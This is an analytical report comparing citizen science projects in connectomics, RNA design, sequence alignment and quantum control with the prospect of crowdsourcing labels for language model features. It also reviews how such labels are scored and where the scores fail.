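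FlyWire, which Seung and Mala Murthy of Princeton University started in 2019, proofread a map of a fruit fly's entire brain. The Transmitter's *Full connectome of adult fruit fly completed with help from citizen scientists* compares it to Wikipedia, because trained members of the public can edit the shared map and their changes appear immediately. Because there was no vote to correct beginners' mistakes, FlyWire had to screen people before they made any edits. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tutorial, a practice copy of the brain and a test. Paid proofreaders also practised on an average of more than 200 cells each. To find volunteers who already had the skill, FlyWire invited Eyewire's top 100 players.

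FlyWire's finished map contains 139,255 nerve cells and took about 33 person-years of proofreading. The hemibrain, an earlier map of part of a fly brain, took 50 person-years for around 20,000 reasonably complete cells. When proofreaders went over 826 of FlyWire's cells again, the old and new versions matched almost perfectly, with a combined precision and recall score of 99.2 per cent.

Hours per millimetre of branch is a better basis for comparison with the 2013 study than hours per cell, because cells differ so much in size. The branches in the FlyWire map total about 149 metres. The work took 33 person-years, or 66,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year, which is roughly 27 minutes per millimetre. Wanner and Vishwanathan estimate that one person tracing by hand takes 2 to 15 hours per millimetre, not counting repeat tracing as a check. Part of the difference is because FlyWire left out many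 of the finest twigs.

### How much of FlyWire did volunteers do?

Research groups did much of the early proofreading, concentrating on the cells they wanted to study. Paid teams managed from Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest. The best figure for the volunteers' share is based on cells rather than hours worked. FlyWire's *Congratulations* (2022) reports that by late September 2022 volunteers had proofread 8,711 different cells since starting in May, or 11 per cent of the 80,000 finished by then. They had also corrected 1,317 cells already marked as complete.

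The volunteers probably did less than 11 per cent of the labour, because they worked in the optic lobe, the part of the fly brain that handles vision, where the average nerve cell has 0.69 mm of branches, compared with 2.13 mm in the central brain. Still, they produced a lot for such a small group. When FlyWire reached 100,000 cells, only 16 volunteers had joined since May 2022, according to its blog.

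Eyewire relied heavily on its most advanced players, who could finish cells quickly. In June 2022, while they were testing FlyWire, players completed only 13 cells in Eyewire, even though the game was still open to everyone (Eyewire, 2022).

After three months of proofreading, FlyWire encouraged its volunteers to name the cells as well. *Neuronal "parts list" and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the volunteers did it. The project gave them a visual guide to known cell types, which they greatly expanded using the scientific literature. Some volunteers wrote a script that started from a named cell, found the cells it connected to, and listed other cells with the same connections, since these were likely to be of the same type.

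They also displayed all the cells of one type together, in "farms". Many types in the optic lobe cover the fly's whole field of view at regular intervals, and the most numerous have about 800 cells, one for each unit of the compound eye. A gap in a farm meant that somebody had missed or misnamed a cell. This check is better than a vote because it can expose a mistake that everyone has made. Features in a language model have no expected number or spacing, so their labellers can't look for gaps.

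The volunteers mostly labelled cells of types that biologists already knew. A team of image analysts at Princeton checked the labels against the literature, labelled the remaining cells and identified the new types. The final list has 226 types, more than twice as many as before.

### Eyewire II

Eyewire II also maps the mouse retina, but uses a much larger sample, nearly a square millimetre in area. An early test version opened in March 2025, at first only to volunteers who had worked on FlyWire (Eyewire, 2025). Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) report in *Eyewire II* that 28 researchers, 72 paid and trained specialists, and 11 volunteers proofread more than 25,000 of the sample's estimated 100,000 nerve cells in twelve months.

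| Type of cell | Median corrections per cell | Median minutes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 0 | 2 |
| Amacrine, narrow | 14 | 19 |
| Amacrine, medium | 33 | 34 |
| Amacrine, wide | 35 | 41 |
| Ganglion | 41 | 39 |

Bipolar cells show the change most clearly. In the first Eyewire they were too difficult for the volunteers. Now at least half of them need no correction, and a person only checks each one for a couple of minutes.

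The finished cells include more than 8,000 bipolar, 13,000 amacrine and 4,000 ganglion cells. Multiplying these numbers by the median times gives roughly 7,000 to 12,000 hours, depending on the mix of amacrine cells. The true total is probably higher, because a few very difficult cells can take far longer than the median. Even so, a handful of people working full-time could do that much work in a year. The 2013 study needed more hours than this for only about 1,000 cells.

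Ströh and colleagues compare Eyewire II with the first Eyewire, where thousands of volunteers took about a year to proofread 400 ganglion cells. Each of those cells required about 9,250 player actions, while the average ganglion cell in Eyewire II needs 55 edits. They calculate that the effort per cell has fallen by a factor of about 170.

Better software probably doesn't account for the whole reduction. Eyewire had 5 to 10 people do each cube. If the 9,250 actions include those repeats, a factor of 5 to 10 comes from trusting one trained person instead of a vote, and better segmentation accounts for the remaining factor of 17 to 34. An edit in Eyewire II may also take more thought than an action in the old game. But the median times per cell are so low that the work has clearly shrunk enormously.

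### Why the open crowd gave way to trained staff

The strongest explanation is that segmentation software improved, which reduced the need for volunteers to colour cubes. Part of this improvement came from outsiders, who made a large contribution through an open contest in 2012 to find the boundaries between cells in electron microscope images. Arganda-Carreras and colleagues report that the winning team had never worked with such images before. It used a deep convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, and this soon became the standard approach. After the contest, another team built on the winner's published results and improved the accuracy by a further factor of more than 2.5.

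Human tracing also helps train the software. The network behind Eyewire II learned from examples that people had prepared for an earlier map of mouse brain tissue, plus some small volumes traced by hand. Kim and colleagues predicted in 2014 that the crowd's work would also make the software more capable. Each project therefore makes the next less dependent on human labour.

It is less clear that the remaining errors are harder. Some are, and Eyewire II's proofreaders work together on difficult spots and defer to the most experienced among them. But Ströh and colleagues say that people can easily see and fix many of the typical errors, such as a large gap in a cell's branches or two cells joined at a single point. A proofreader needs to see the whole cell and have some knowledge of what it should look like, which favours someone who has already corrected hundreds of cells over a newcomer with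 little time.

FlyWire's remaining errors are a problem of quantity more than difficulty. Most of the places where fly nerve cells receive signals are on tiny twigs, which the software often failed to connect to the rest of the cell. Only 44.7 per cent of the receiving sites in the map belong to a proofread cell. To raise this to 50 per cent, people would have to deal with more than 700,000 further fragments, which would take almost six person-years even at one minute each. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect the improvement to come from better images and software, although the work seems well suited to a large crowd.

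Software has also begun to look for errors, but people still fix them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative augmented reconstruction of 3D neuron morphology in mouse and human brains*, built a shared platform for tracing nerve cells in light microscope images. One neural network regularly checks the tracings for false branching points, and another checks for branches that stop too early. On 20 mouse cells, they were right about 85 to 90 per cent of the time or better. Six volunteers traced one of the cells with this help, and an expert who reviewed the result changed less than 2 per cent of it. That is a good result, but it came from a small team checking one another's work, and thousands of strangers might not match it.

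Volunteers still contribute to the largest projects. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, lists citizen scientists among its proofreaders, alongside academics and dedicated teams.

More than 30 laboratories now contribute to Eyewire II, partly because it needs experts to identify cell types. Experts label some of the cells, and a program learns from these to predict the types of the rest from their shapes. If no expert has labelled a cell, the program's prediction becomes the final label when its confidence is above 75 per cent. If an expert's label is not among the program's three most likely types, or the program gives it a probability below 10 per cent, the cell gets no final label until someone resolves the conflict.

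Software sorted about 42,000 bipolar cells into the 15 types that biologists already knew, using the cells' shapes and the depth of their branches. Most of the cells had not been proofread when the software sorted them. People then removed cells that were too close to others of the same type and helped separate two types that look almost identical in the part of the retina imaged so far.

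## Why did other science games and volunteer projects succeed or stall?

The projects that succeeded gave people work that software of the time did poorly, and they had some way to check the answers. Fraxinus, a game about a tree disease, roughly met both conditions, but nearly all its players stopped playing within ten days. Quantum Moves, a physics game, became famous because its players seemed to beat an algorithm, but an outside researcher later found a mistake in the algorithm's code.

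### Sorting galaxies

Galaxy Zoo, which opened in 2007, shows volunteers a photograph of a galaxy and asks simple questions about its shape, such as whether it has spiral arms. Volunteers don't need to know astronomy, and they can classify each image independently of the others. Several people look at each galaxy, so astronomers can see where the volunteers disagree. *Ten simple rules to create a serious game* (Baaden, Delalande and colleagues, 2018) reports that the project had led to 48 publications by 2014.

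Volunteers also found new classes of galaxies. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, point out that people on such projects sometimes make discoveries by accident while doing the task they signed up for. A program that could only answer a project's fixed questions could not report anything unexpected.

Astronomers later used the volunteers' answers to train neural networks that classify galaxies automatically. Brain mapping also began with human effort and moved to automation later, but feature labelling has started with language models writing most of the labels.

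### RNA designs that go to the laboratory

In Eterna, released in 2011, players design RNA, a chain of four kinds of nucleotide that folds as the nucleotides pair with one another. *Power to the people* (Rowles, 2013) describes a typical round. The player starts with a target shape and a chain made entirely of adenine, one of the four nucleotides, then swaps some of the adenines for other nucleotides until the chain should fold into the target.

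Like Foldit, Eterna gives players an imperfect estimate of how well a design will fold, but its researchers can test far more designs than Foldit's could. *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* (2022) describes how they could ask players for RNA designs and test tens of thousands of them, because repurposed DNA-sequencing chips can measure designs in bulk. Players then get the results, so they can see where the estimate was wrong and adjust their next designs.

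*Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs* (2025) describes a series of puzzles that introduced a hard problem in stages. The first sensors responded to a single RNA molecule. One puzzle asked for a sensor that switches on when the molecule is present, and another asked for one that switches off. Players later designed sensors that respond to several molecules at once.

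Some of the results are impressive. In *Community science designed ribosomes with beneficial phenotypes* (2023), players had 15 weeks to redesign the RNA of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell. Their designs outperformed computer-predicted ones. In *Minimization of the E. coli ribosome, aided and optimized by community science* (2024), Tangpradabkul, Palo and colleagues tried to make the ribosome's core work as a separate piece, 284 nucleotides long. An Eterna player changed 12 of the nucleotides. The new version folded better and was much better at binding small molecules that imitate the ribosome's usual partners. But the researchers compared it with the natural sequence, so the experiment doesn't show whether software could have found the same changes.

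It is also hard to say how much of Eterna's success comes from human effort, because players may use any tools they like, including design algorithms. Researchers have used the players' moves and strategies to build *EternaBrain* (2019), a program for automating RNA design.

### A puzzle inside a shooting game

Most science games have to find their own players, but Borderlands Science was built into a game that people were already playing. In April 2020, its developers added it to *Borderlands 3*, a commercial shooting game, as an arcade machine. *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game* (Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari et al., 2024) reports that 4.45 million people had visited the machine by May 2023, and over 4 million of them had finished the ten-minute tutorial and at least one real puzzle. By comparison, Galaxy Zoo took ten years to reach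 a million participants.

The puzzles help biologists work out how gut microbes are related by lining up the same stretch of RNA from many microbes and seeing where the letters differ. Evolution adds and removes letters, so some sequences need gaps before they line up. In the game, each sequence is a pile of 4 to 10 coloured bricks, and the player sees 7 to 20 piles. The player inserts a limited number of gap bricks so that the colours match a set of guides. A simple program plays each puzzle first, and the player has to beat its score to move on.

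Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues designed the game first and then fitted the science to it. This seems to have kept people playing. The median player completed 12 puzzles, compared with two in Phylo, an earlier game about the same kind of problem. About 90 per cent of people who looked at the puzzle went on to play, compared with about 10 per cent for Phylo.

But each puzzle was less useful to the scientists. A few hundred Phylo puzzles can improve a small alignment, while Borderlands Science combined about 75 million solutions from its first year or so. Around 43 people solved each puzzle. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the solutions because they scored too low or differed too much from other players' solutions, and treated the rest as votes.

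To judge the result, the researchers built family trees of the microbes from the players' alignment and from several programs' alignments. They then measured how far each tree was from a reference tree:

| Source of the alignment | Distance from the reference tree (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Borderlands Science players | 48.4 |
| Simple greedy program | 65.0 |
| MAFFT | 66.4 |
| MUSCLE | 86.1 |
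| PASTA, the players' starting point | 87.2 |

The players won clearly, but even the greedy program did much better than PASTA. The researchers had used tree measures like these to tune how they combined the players' answers, which favours the players. The reference tree itself came from SEPP, a program that fits new sequences into an established tree.

A fairer test measured how well the trees separated people by health and habits, such as whether they had diabetes or how often they brushed their teeth. Of 74 such traits, the players' tree gave the statistically stronger result on 13 and SEPP's on 10. So millions of people produced a tree about as good as the best available method's. The two methods did well on different traits, so biologists might gain from using both.

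### How Fraxinus lost its players

Fraxinus was also a game about lining up genetic sequences. Its makers released it on Facebook in August 2013, soon after a fungus that kills ash trees had reached England. Players lined up short pieces of the fungus's genetic code, drawn as rows of coloured leaves, with a reference sequence. The game scored each alignment with a formula:

score = 5 × matches − 3 × mismatches − 5 × gaps opened − 2 × gaps extended

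*Lessons from Fraxinus, a crowd-sourced citizen science game in genomics* (Rallapalli, Saunders and colleagues, 2015) compared players' alignments with those of BWA, a standard program. Where the two differed, the players' version matched the reference more closely in 15 per cent of cases and BWA's in 6 per cent. In the remaining 78 per cent they were equally close. Players did best on puzzles with missing or extra letters, where their version was closer 29 per cent of the time and BWA's 4 per cent. The players improved on BWA, but it was the only program in the comparison, and a closer match to the reference isn't always the biologically correct one.

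The game attracted 25,614 people in 51 weeks. Only 7,357 of them answered any puzzles, and 49 people gave half of the answers. About 97.5 per cent of players were active for ten days or less. Each round of publicity brought in about 150 new players but only two or three returning ones.

Rallapalli and colleagues fitted a simple model to these figures. On day d after the launch, the numbers of players were roughly:

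new players = 5,000 × d^(−1.303)

returning players = 1,000 × d^(−0.764)

The model estimates about 59 new players and 74 returning players on day 30. New players spent 12.5 minutes each on the game and returning players about 70 minutes a day, so new players contributed about 12 hours that day and returning players 87. The model's total for the year is 936 days of playing time, close to the actual 924, as expected, because its makers fitted it to the same game.

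They also used the model to test whether word of mouth could have kept Fraxinus going. It could have done better than a big launch only under unrealistic assumptions, such as every player recruiting ten others on their first day and the supply of new people never running out. Volunteers do most of the work on a project like this in the first few weeks, so the puzzles need to be ready by then.

### A few people do most of the work

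Fraxinus is an extreme case of a common pattern in which a few volunteers do most of the work. Sauermann and Franzoni studied the first 180 days of seven projects that started in 2010 on Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo. Volunteers' tasks included classifying images of the Moon, searching for planets around other stars and copying out old ships' logbooks. The top 10 per cent of contributors did an average of 79 per cent of the work, with a range of 71 to 88 per cent across the projects. On average, only 27 per cent of people ever came back, and they made 85 per cent of the classifications.

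The best contributors differed from the others mainly in spending more time. They were also about 14 per cent faster, but not on their first day, so the speed probably came from practice. Even they came back less often over time. Among people who were active on at least seven days, the average break grew from about five days after the first visit to about eight days before the seventh.

Still, 100,386 people contributed 129,540 hours. Sauermann and Franzoni valued this at about $1.55 million at the wages of student research assistants. Paying crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk for the same classifications would have cost almost exactly as much. That is a lot of money for seven research teams, but not for a company that trains large AI models. Such a company could buy this much human labelling and wouldn't have to worry about whether volunteers came back.

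The pool of regular volunteers is also smaller than the headline numbers suggest. Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying online citizen science*, counted how many people did at least one task in a 30-day period ending in June 2021:

| Platform | People who had ever contributed | Active in June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Zooniverse | 2,326,955 | 20,748 |
| Eyewire | 266,635 | 714 |
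| Eterna | 251,306 | 614 |
| Foldit | 119,183 | 465 |

A new project would have to compete for these people or find its own. Nature projects do much better. The bird-watching site eBird had 341,990 active users that month, nearly half of everyone who had ever contributed. Birdwatchers were presumably going out to look at birds anyway, and it is hard to think of a hobby that involves looking at language model features.

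The people who do volunteer may be well suited to interpretability. Among Foldit players who mentioned their occupation in their profile, 80 per cent worked in science or IT. People who fill in a profile tend to be keener than average, so this figure is probably more representative of regular players than of everyone who tried the game.

### What points, ranks and teams achieve

Points show players how they are doing and can steer effort towards what the scientists need. It is less clear whether they keep people playing. In Fraxinus, the number of puzzles people did per day fell over time at every level of success, so winning didn't stop players from losing interest. Baaden and colleagues warn that only some people enjoy competition, and that a score alone gives players little information and can mislead them.

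Points also encourage players to do whatever earns points. Fraxinus gave a point for every answer and another for the highest score on a puzzle, which a rival could "steal" by doing better. Of the 154,038 answers it received, 35,921 were empty. Many of these came in on days with publicity, so confused newcomers probably sent some of them, but giving a point for any submission probably encouraged them too. A game that gave points for every feature label would risk attracting careless labels, which are harder to spot than empty ones.

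When Foldit's researchers offered players authorship on scientific articles, the players preferred to appear under their team's name. Baaden and colleagues also observe that games with active forums tend to be the ones that produce scientific results. This might be because discussion helps people solve problems, or because a game with good players gets a lively forum. But discussion can also make a vote among players less reliable, since people who talk to one another may copy one another's mistakes.

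Zooniverse attracts volunteers without a game, even though they are anonymous, can't see one another's work and receive no payment or formal credit. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) reports a randomised trial on the platform in which some volunteers were given clearer information about either the result the scientists wanted or how much work the task would take. Both kinds of information led people to contribute less but improved the quality of their contributions. That would be a good trade for a project that already has more answers than it can check.

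The size of the task may matter as well. *Storm Crowds* examines a Zooniverse project about cyclones that combined two tasks volunteers could previously do separately. Its theoretical model predicts that people contribute more when they can do one task without the other. If this is right, a labelling project should let people check labels without having to write them.

### Quantum Moves and the weak baseline

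In the best-known level of Quantum Moves, BringHomeWater, an atom appears as liquid sitting in a well. The player moves a second well across the screen, picks up the liquid and carries it back to a target area as quickly as possible without spilling it. The wells represent optical tweezers, laser beams that hold atoms in place, and moving atoms quickly is useful for building quantum computers. The score is based on the fidelity:

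F = |⟨φ|U|ψ⟩|²

Here ψ is the atom's starting state, U is the combined effect of all the player's moves, and φ is the state the atom should end up in. A perfect result has a fidelity of 1. The aim is to reach at least 0.999 in the shortest possible time.

Sørensen and colleagues reported in *Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games* (2015; published in Nature in 2016) that players succeeded where purely numerical methods failed. The researchers used players' solutions as starting points for a computer to refine, and got much better results than their own algorithm, KASS, did in 740 million trials from random starting points.

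Sels (2017), in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, tried a very simple method. It divides the journey into short time steps, say 40, and starts with a random tweezer position for each. It then adjusts one step at a time, trying all 128 allowed positions while the other steps stay fixed, and keeps the best. It repeats this for all the steps until nothing improves. With 40 steps, each round takes 5,120 trials and a few seconds on a laptop, and many runs finished after about four rounds. The method found very good solutions, and the results from 100 random starts differed by only about 1 per cent.

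Sels also explained why the problem was so easy. A tweezer can only pull so hard before the atom escapes, which limits its acceleration to A/(mσ√e), where A is the tweezer's strength, σ its width and m the atom's mass. A smooth trip of length L in time T, starting and ending at rest, needs an acceleration of up to 6L/T². Setting the two equal gives the shortest time in which such a trip is possible:

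T = √(6mLσ√e / A)

With the game's values, the formula gives 0.092 to 0.102 in the game's units of time, and in simulations the fidelity rises sharply at around that point. The formula contains no quantum mechanics. The best strategy is much like carrying a full glass of water, which is why the players were good at it.

Grønlund (2019), in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, repeated the test and added two other standard methods. All of them beat every player by a wide margin. One was a version of the Krotov method, on which KASS was also based, so KASS's poor result was puzzling. After almost half a year, Grønlund obtained the original code and found a sign error, described in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation* (2020). KASS was supposed to adjust the tweezer's strength to improve the result, but the error made it adjust the strength in the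 wrong direction and gradually turn the tweezer off. With only that sign corrected, the same code beat all the players' solutions.

Nature retracted the paper in July 2020 at its authors' request. In their notice, quoted in Science News's *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*, they attributed the retraction to an error in their computer code and wrote that "the quantitative results reported are not valid". In ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the team gives a milder verdict than Grønlund's and puts the corrected algorithm roughly on par with the original results. But those results came from players and a computer working together, so even by the team's account, the players added nothing the algorithm couldn't do alone.

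In December 2018, a year before Grønlund found the error, the team released a sequel with a built-in optimiser and problems of varying difficulty. Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, found that players using the optimiser did about as well as the best standard methods running on a computer cluster. Only the players' solutions, refined further by the cluster, came close to the best possible on all three problems. People may therefore still be useful for suggesting where to start, but this is a much smaller claim than the one made in 2016.

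Quantum Moves had an accurate score and a task that people could learn quickly, but neither helped once someone ran a working algorithm. Projects should compare a crowd with the best software available, preferably run by someone who would be happy if the software did better. For feature labels, this means a current language model with a carefully written prompt, since beating an old model with a poor prompt would prove very little.

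The table below sets these projects, along with Foldit and Eyewire, against the six conditions for a successful crowd.

| Project | Trustworthy score | Tasks that divide | Skill that can be taught | Errors that can be caught | People who stay | No cheaper machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foldit | For prediction; weaker for design | Yes | Yes, with long practice | Laboratory tests | Few | Until AlphaFold |
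| Eyewire | Agreement between players | Yes | Yes, over tens of hours | Votes and staff | Few | Until segmentation improved |
| Galaxy Zoo | No score | Yes | Yes, in minutes | Repeat answers | Few | Until neural networks |
| Eterna | Imperfect, but laboratory results correct it | Yes | Yes, in stages | Laboratory tests | Few | Unclear; players use software too |
| Borderlands Science | Rough | Yes | Yes, in ten minutes | About 43 solutions per puzzle | Many, but briefly | Best software about equal |
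| Fraxinus | Fair | Yes | Yes | Repeat answers | Very few | Software usually equal |
| Quantum Moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Physics simulation | Unknown | No, a laptop was enough |

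## Is there a score that tells a player when a feature label is right?

No existing score for labels is as trustworthy as the Rosetta energy was for Foldit players predicting structures. The usual scores measure how well someone who knows only the label can predict when the feature will be active. They are good at separating a sensible label from a random one, but they often miss a label that is too broad. A high score also doesn't show that the feature has much effect on the model's output.

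### Predicting activity from a label

A labelling game would have one advantage over Eyewire, because running the model on a passage gives the feature's true activation at every token, so players don't need to vote on it. A person or a language model still has to judge whether a label such as "dogs" fits the passage, and that judgement is uncertain. A score compares these judgements with the activations.

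Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the simulation score, which became the standard. They worked at OpenAI and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 reads some passages, with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a label.
2. GPT-4 then receives the label and passages without activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
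3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a.

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ(a_i − ā)² × Σ(s_i − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Most of the labels scored poorly, and fewer than 1 per cent reached 0.8.

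Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe detection scoring, in which a language model only has to judge, using the label, whether the feature is active somewhere in a passage. They argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no test, because a typical feature is off almost everywhere and the main thing to predict is whether it is on at all. A 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI describes a version that uses 50 passages in which the feature is active, from weakly to strongly, and 20 random passages in which it is off. Detection is more forgiving than simulation, since a label can score well without identifying the right token. In a variant called fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate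 the feature.

### A label that is too broad

Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, all of them about guide dogs. A player reads the strongest examples and writes "dogs". This label fits all 100 passages, but it also fits 900 passages about other dogs, in which the feature is off. Eyewire's two measures of accuracy work for labels too:

recall = active passages that the label fits / all active passages = 100/100 = 100%

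precision = active passages that the label fits / all passages that the label fits = 100/1,000 = 10%

The correlation takes both kinds of error into account. If each passage counts as 1 or 0, the formula above becomes

r = (N × B − A × L) / √( A(N − A) × L(N − L) )

where N is the number of passages, A the number in which the feature is active, L the number that the label fits, and B the number that satisfy both conditions. For "dogs" this gives 900,000 / 2,985,000, or about 0.30.

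Somebody who looks only at the strongest examples will think the label is perfect, because every one of them mentions a dog. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this may be the most common way of testing labels: researchers show crowdworkers the top examples and ask whether the label fits. It measures recall and nothing else. (Oikarinen and others later paid raters to look beyond the top examples.)

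Adding a few random passages doesn't help much. The simulation score for GPT-2's neurons used five top passages and five random ones. Each random passage has a 9 per cent chance of being about some other kind of dog while the feature is off. There is a 62 per cent chance (0.91⁵) that none of the five is such a passage, in which case the test contains no evidence against the label "dogs".

Detection has the same weakness. Suppose a second player writes "guide dogs", which fits no inactive passages but misses 10 of the active ones because they describe the animal in other words. Detection accuracy in this table is the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones:

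| Measure | "Dogs" | "Guide dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 90% |
| Precision | 10% | 100% |
| Detection accuracy | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Correlation over all passages | 0.30 | 0.95 |

By detection accuracy, the worse label wins.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this problem into two sanity checks. The missing-labels test takes a correct label and randomly marks half of the passages it fits as not fitting. The extra-labels test instead marks enough random other passages as fitting to double the total. Any usable measure should fall in both tests. A perfect label for the guide-dog feature has a correlation of 1, which falls to 0.71 in the first test and 0.70 in the second. Precision fails the first test because it stays at 100 per cent, and recall fails the second for the same reason.

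They ran both tests on 18 measures, using neurons from image and language models. Only five passed, including ordinary correlation. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of neurons, but for only 60 per cent when half of the inputs came from the top examples, as in the simulation score. Most failures came from rare concepts. When a concept appeared in more than a tenth of the inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels, but autoencoder features are usually much rarer than that.

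One remedy is to calculate the correlation over a large, random set of passages. But someone then has to judge whether the label fits each passage, and for a rare feature the answer will nearly always be no.

### Convincing labels that are wrong

A player can't assume a label is right just because the examples clearly belong together. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated the neuron asked about the meanings of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each set suggested an obvious label that was wrong as a general description of the neuron.

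The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in 14 per cent of the random sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets furthest along random directions in the network's activity, which there was no reason to think represented concepts. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Different collections of text also occupy different regions of the network's activity, which is why the pattern changes with the collection. A labelling game should therefore draw its passages from several kinds of text.

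High scores can mislead as well. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 neuron labels written by GPT-4, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had a language model write sentences that fitted each label and checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active and checked whether the label fitted.

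The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels had some predictive value, since labels paired with random neurons predicted nothing. But within this group, a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate label (the correlation was −0.1). This may be partly because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a range narrow enough to hide a relationship.

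Automatic checks can also miss why a label fails. *DECODE* (2026) compared an automatic process with a reference set of 233 features that experts had sorted by hand. Of the features whose activations the experts had classed as noisy, the automatic process classed 10 per cent as noisy and 58 per cent as "well-explained". The set had a disproportionate share of difficult features, so the error rate on ordinary ones is probably lower.

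### Good scores from random networks

Even an accurate label may describe something the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies couldn't produce sensible text. Yet in the larger models, labels for the copies' features scored about as well as labels for the originals' features. When the researchers instead fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, the scores fell nearly to chance.

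The score may be right here, because even a random network processes each word differently. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a single word, and "the word 'river'" may be an accurate label for it. The random networks' features did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the label scores didn't reflect this difference.

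Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They kept some of its parts at or near random values and trained the rest. Labels for its features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. In another experiment, they built artificial activity from 3,200 known features so that they could check which ones an autoencoder found. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four leading types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of them all, although they reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. The fourth found 43 per cent. Even if players labelled every feature in such an autoencoder correctly, they could still miss most of the features in the activity.

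### Changing a feature and watching the output

Sharkey and colleagues advise treating a label as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it in other ways. One way is to change the neuron or feature and see whether the model's output changes as the label predicts.

Huang and colleagues did this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with the one it had when the prompt contained 2000 instead. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001. They never found a single neuron that changed an answer this way, so they also replaced the activations of groups of neurons. On most tasks, groups chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as random groups. Groups chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect, so the poor result was at least partly due to the labels.

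Some features are easier to understand from their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. To score labels for such features, they have the model write text both with and without a change to the feature, and ask a second language model how probable the label is given each text:

S = average of [ log p(label | text with the change) − log p(label | normal text) ]

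A positive score means the change made the label easier to guess. Comparisons are fair only if the changes are equally strong, because a very strong one can make the model repeat a few words, which is easy to label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested labels on both inputs and outputs, and got the best results on both by combining methods that look at each.

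These tests are the closest thing a labelling game has to Foldit's laboratory experiments, but they are less decisive. Korznikov and colleagues found that their partly random autoencoders were as good as trained ones for making targeted changes to a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). Researchers also disagree about methods that search for the best direction to change. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these methods can create illusions of their own. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answer that the 2023 paper's definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments were set up.

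### Features that split, leak and disappear

Some labels are hard to score because of feature splitting, in which one general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, "mathematics" might split into "algebra" and "geometry". A player who labels the algebra feature "mathematics" has chosen too broad a label, as did the player who wrote "dogs".

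Feature absorption leaves exceptions in a general feature, as with the "starts with S" feature that stays off for "short" and "small". This can happen even when the autoencoder has a fixed limit on the number of active features and doesn't penalize their strength. Without absorption, the autoencoder would use two features for "short", one for the first letter and one for the word. If the word feature also includes the first-letter information, the autoencoder can represent "short" with that feature alone and activate another feature instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features at a time. Jin and colleagues reduce both splitting and absorption by adding a training penalty on pairs of features that point in similar directions.

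Because of absorption, the label that scores best may not be the most useful one. Suppose 1,000 passages contain a word starting with S, but in 200 of them the only such words are "short" and "small", so the feature is off. The label "words starting with S" then has a precision of 80 per cent. Adding "except 'short' and 'small'" raises it to 100 per cent. The longer label predicts the feature better, but the exception is an accident of how the autoencoder was trained, so someone who wants to know which concepts the model uses may prefer the shorter label.

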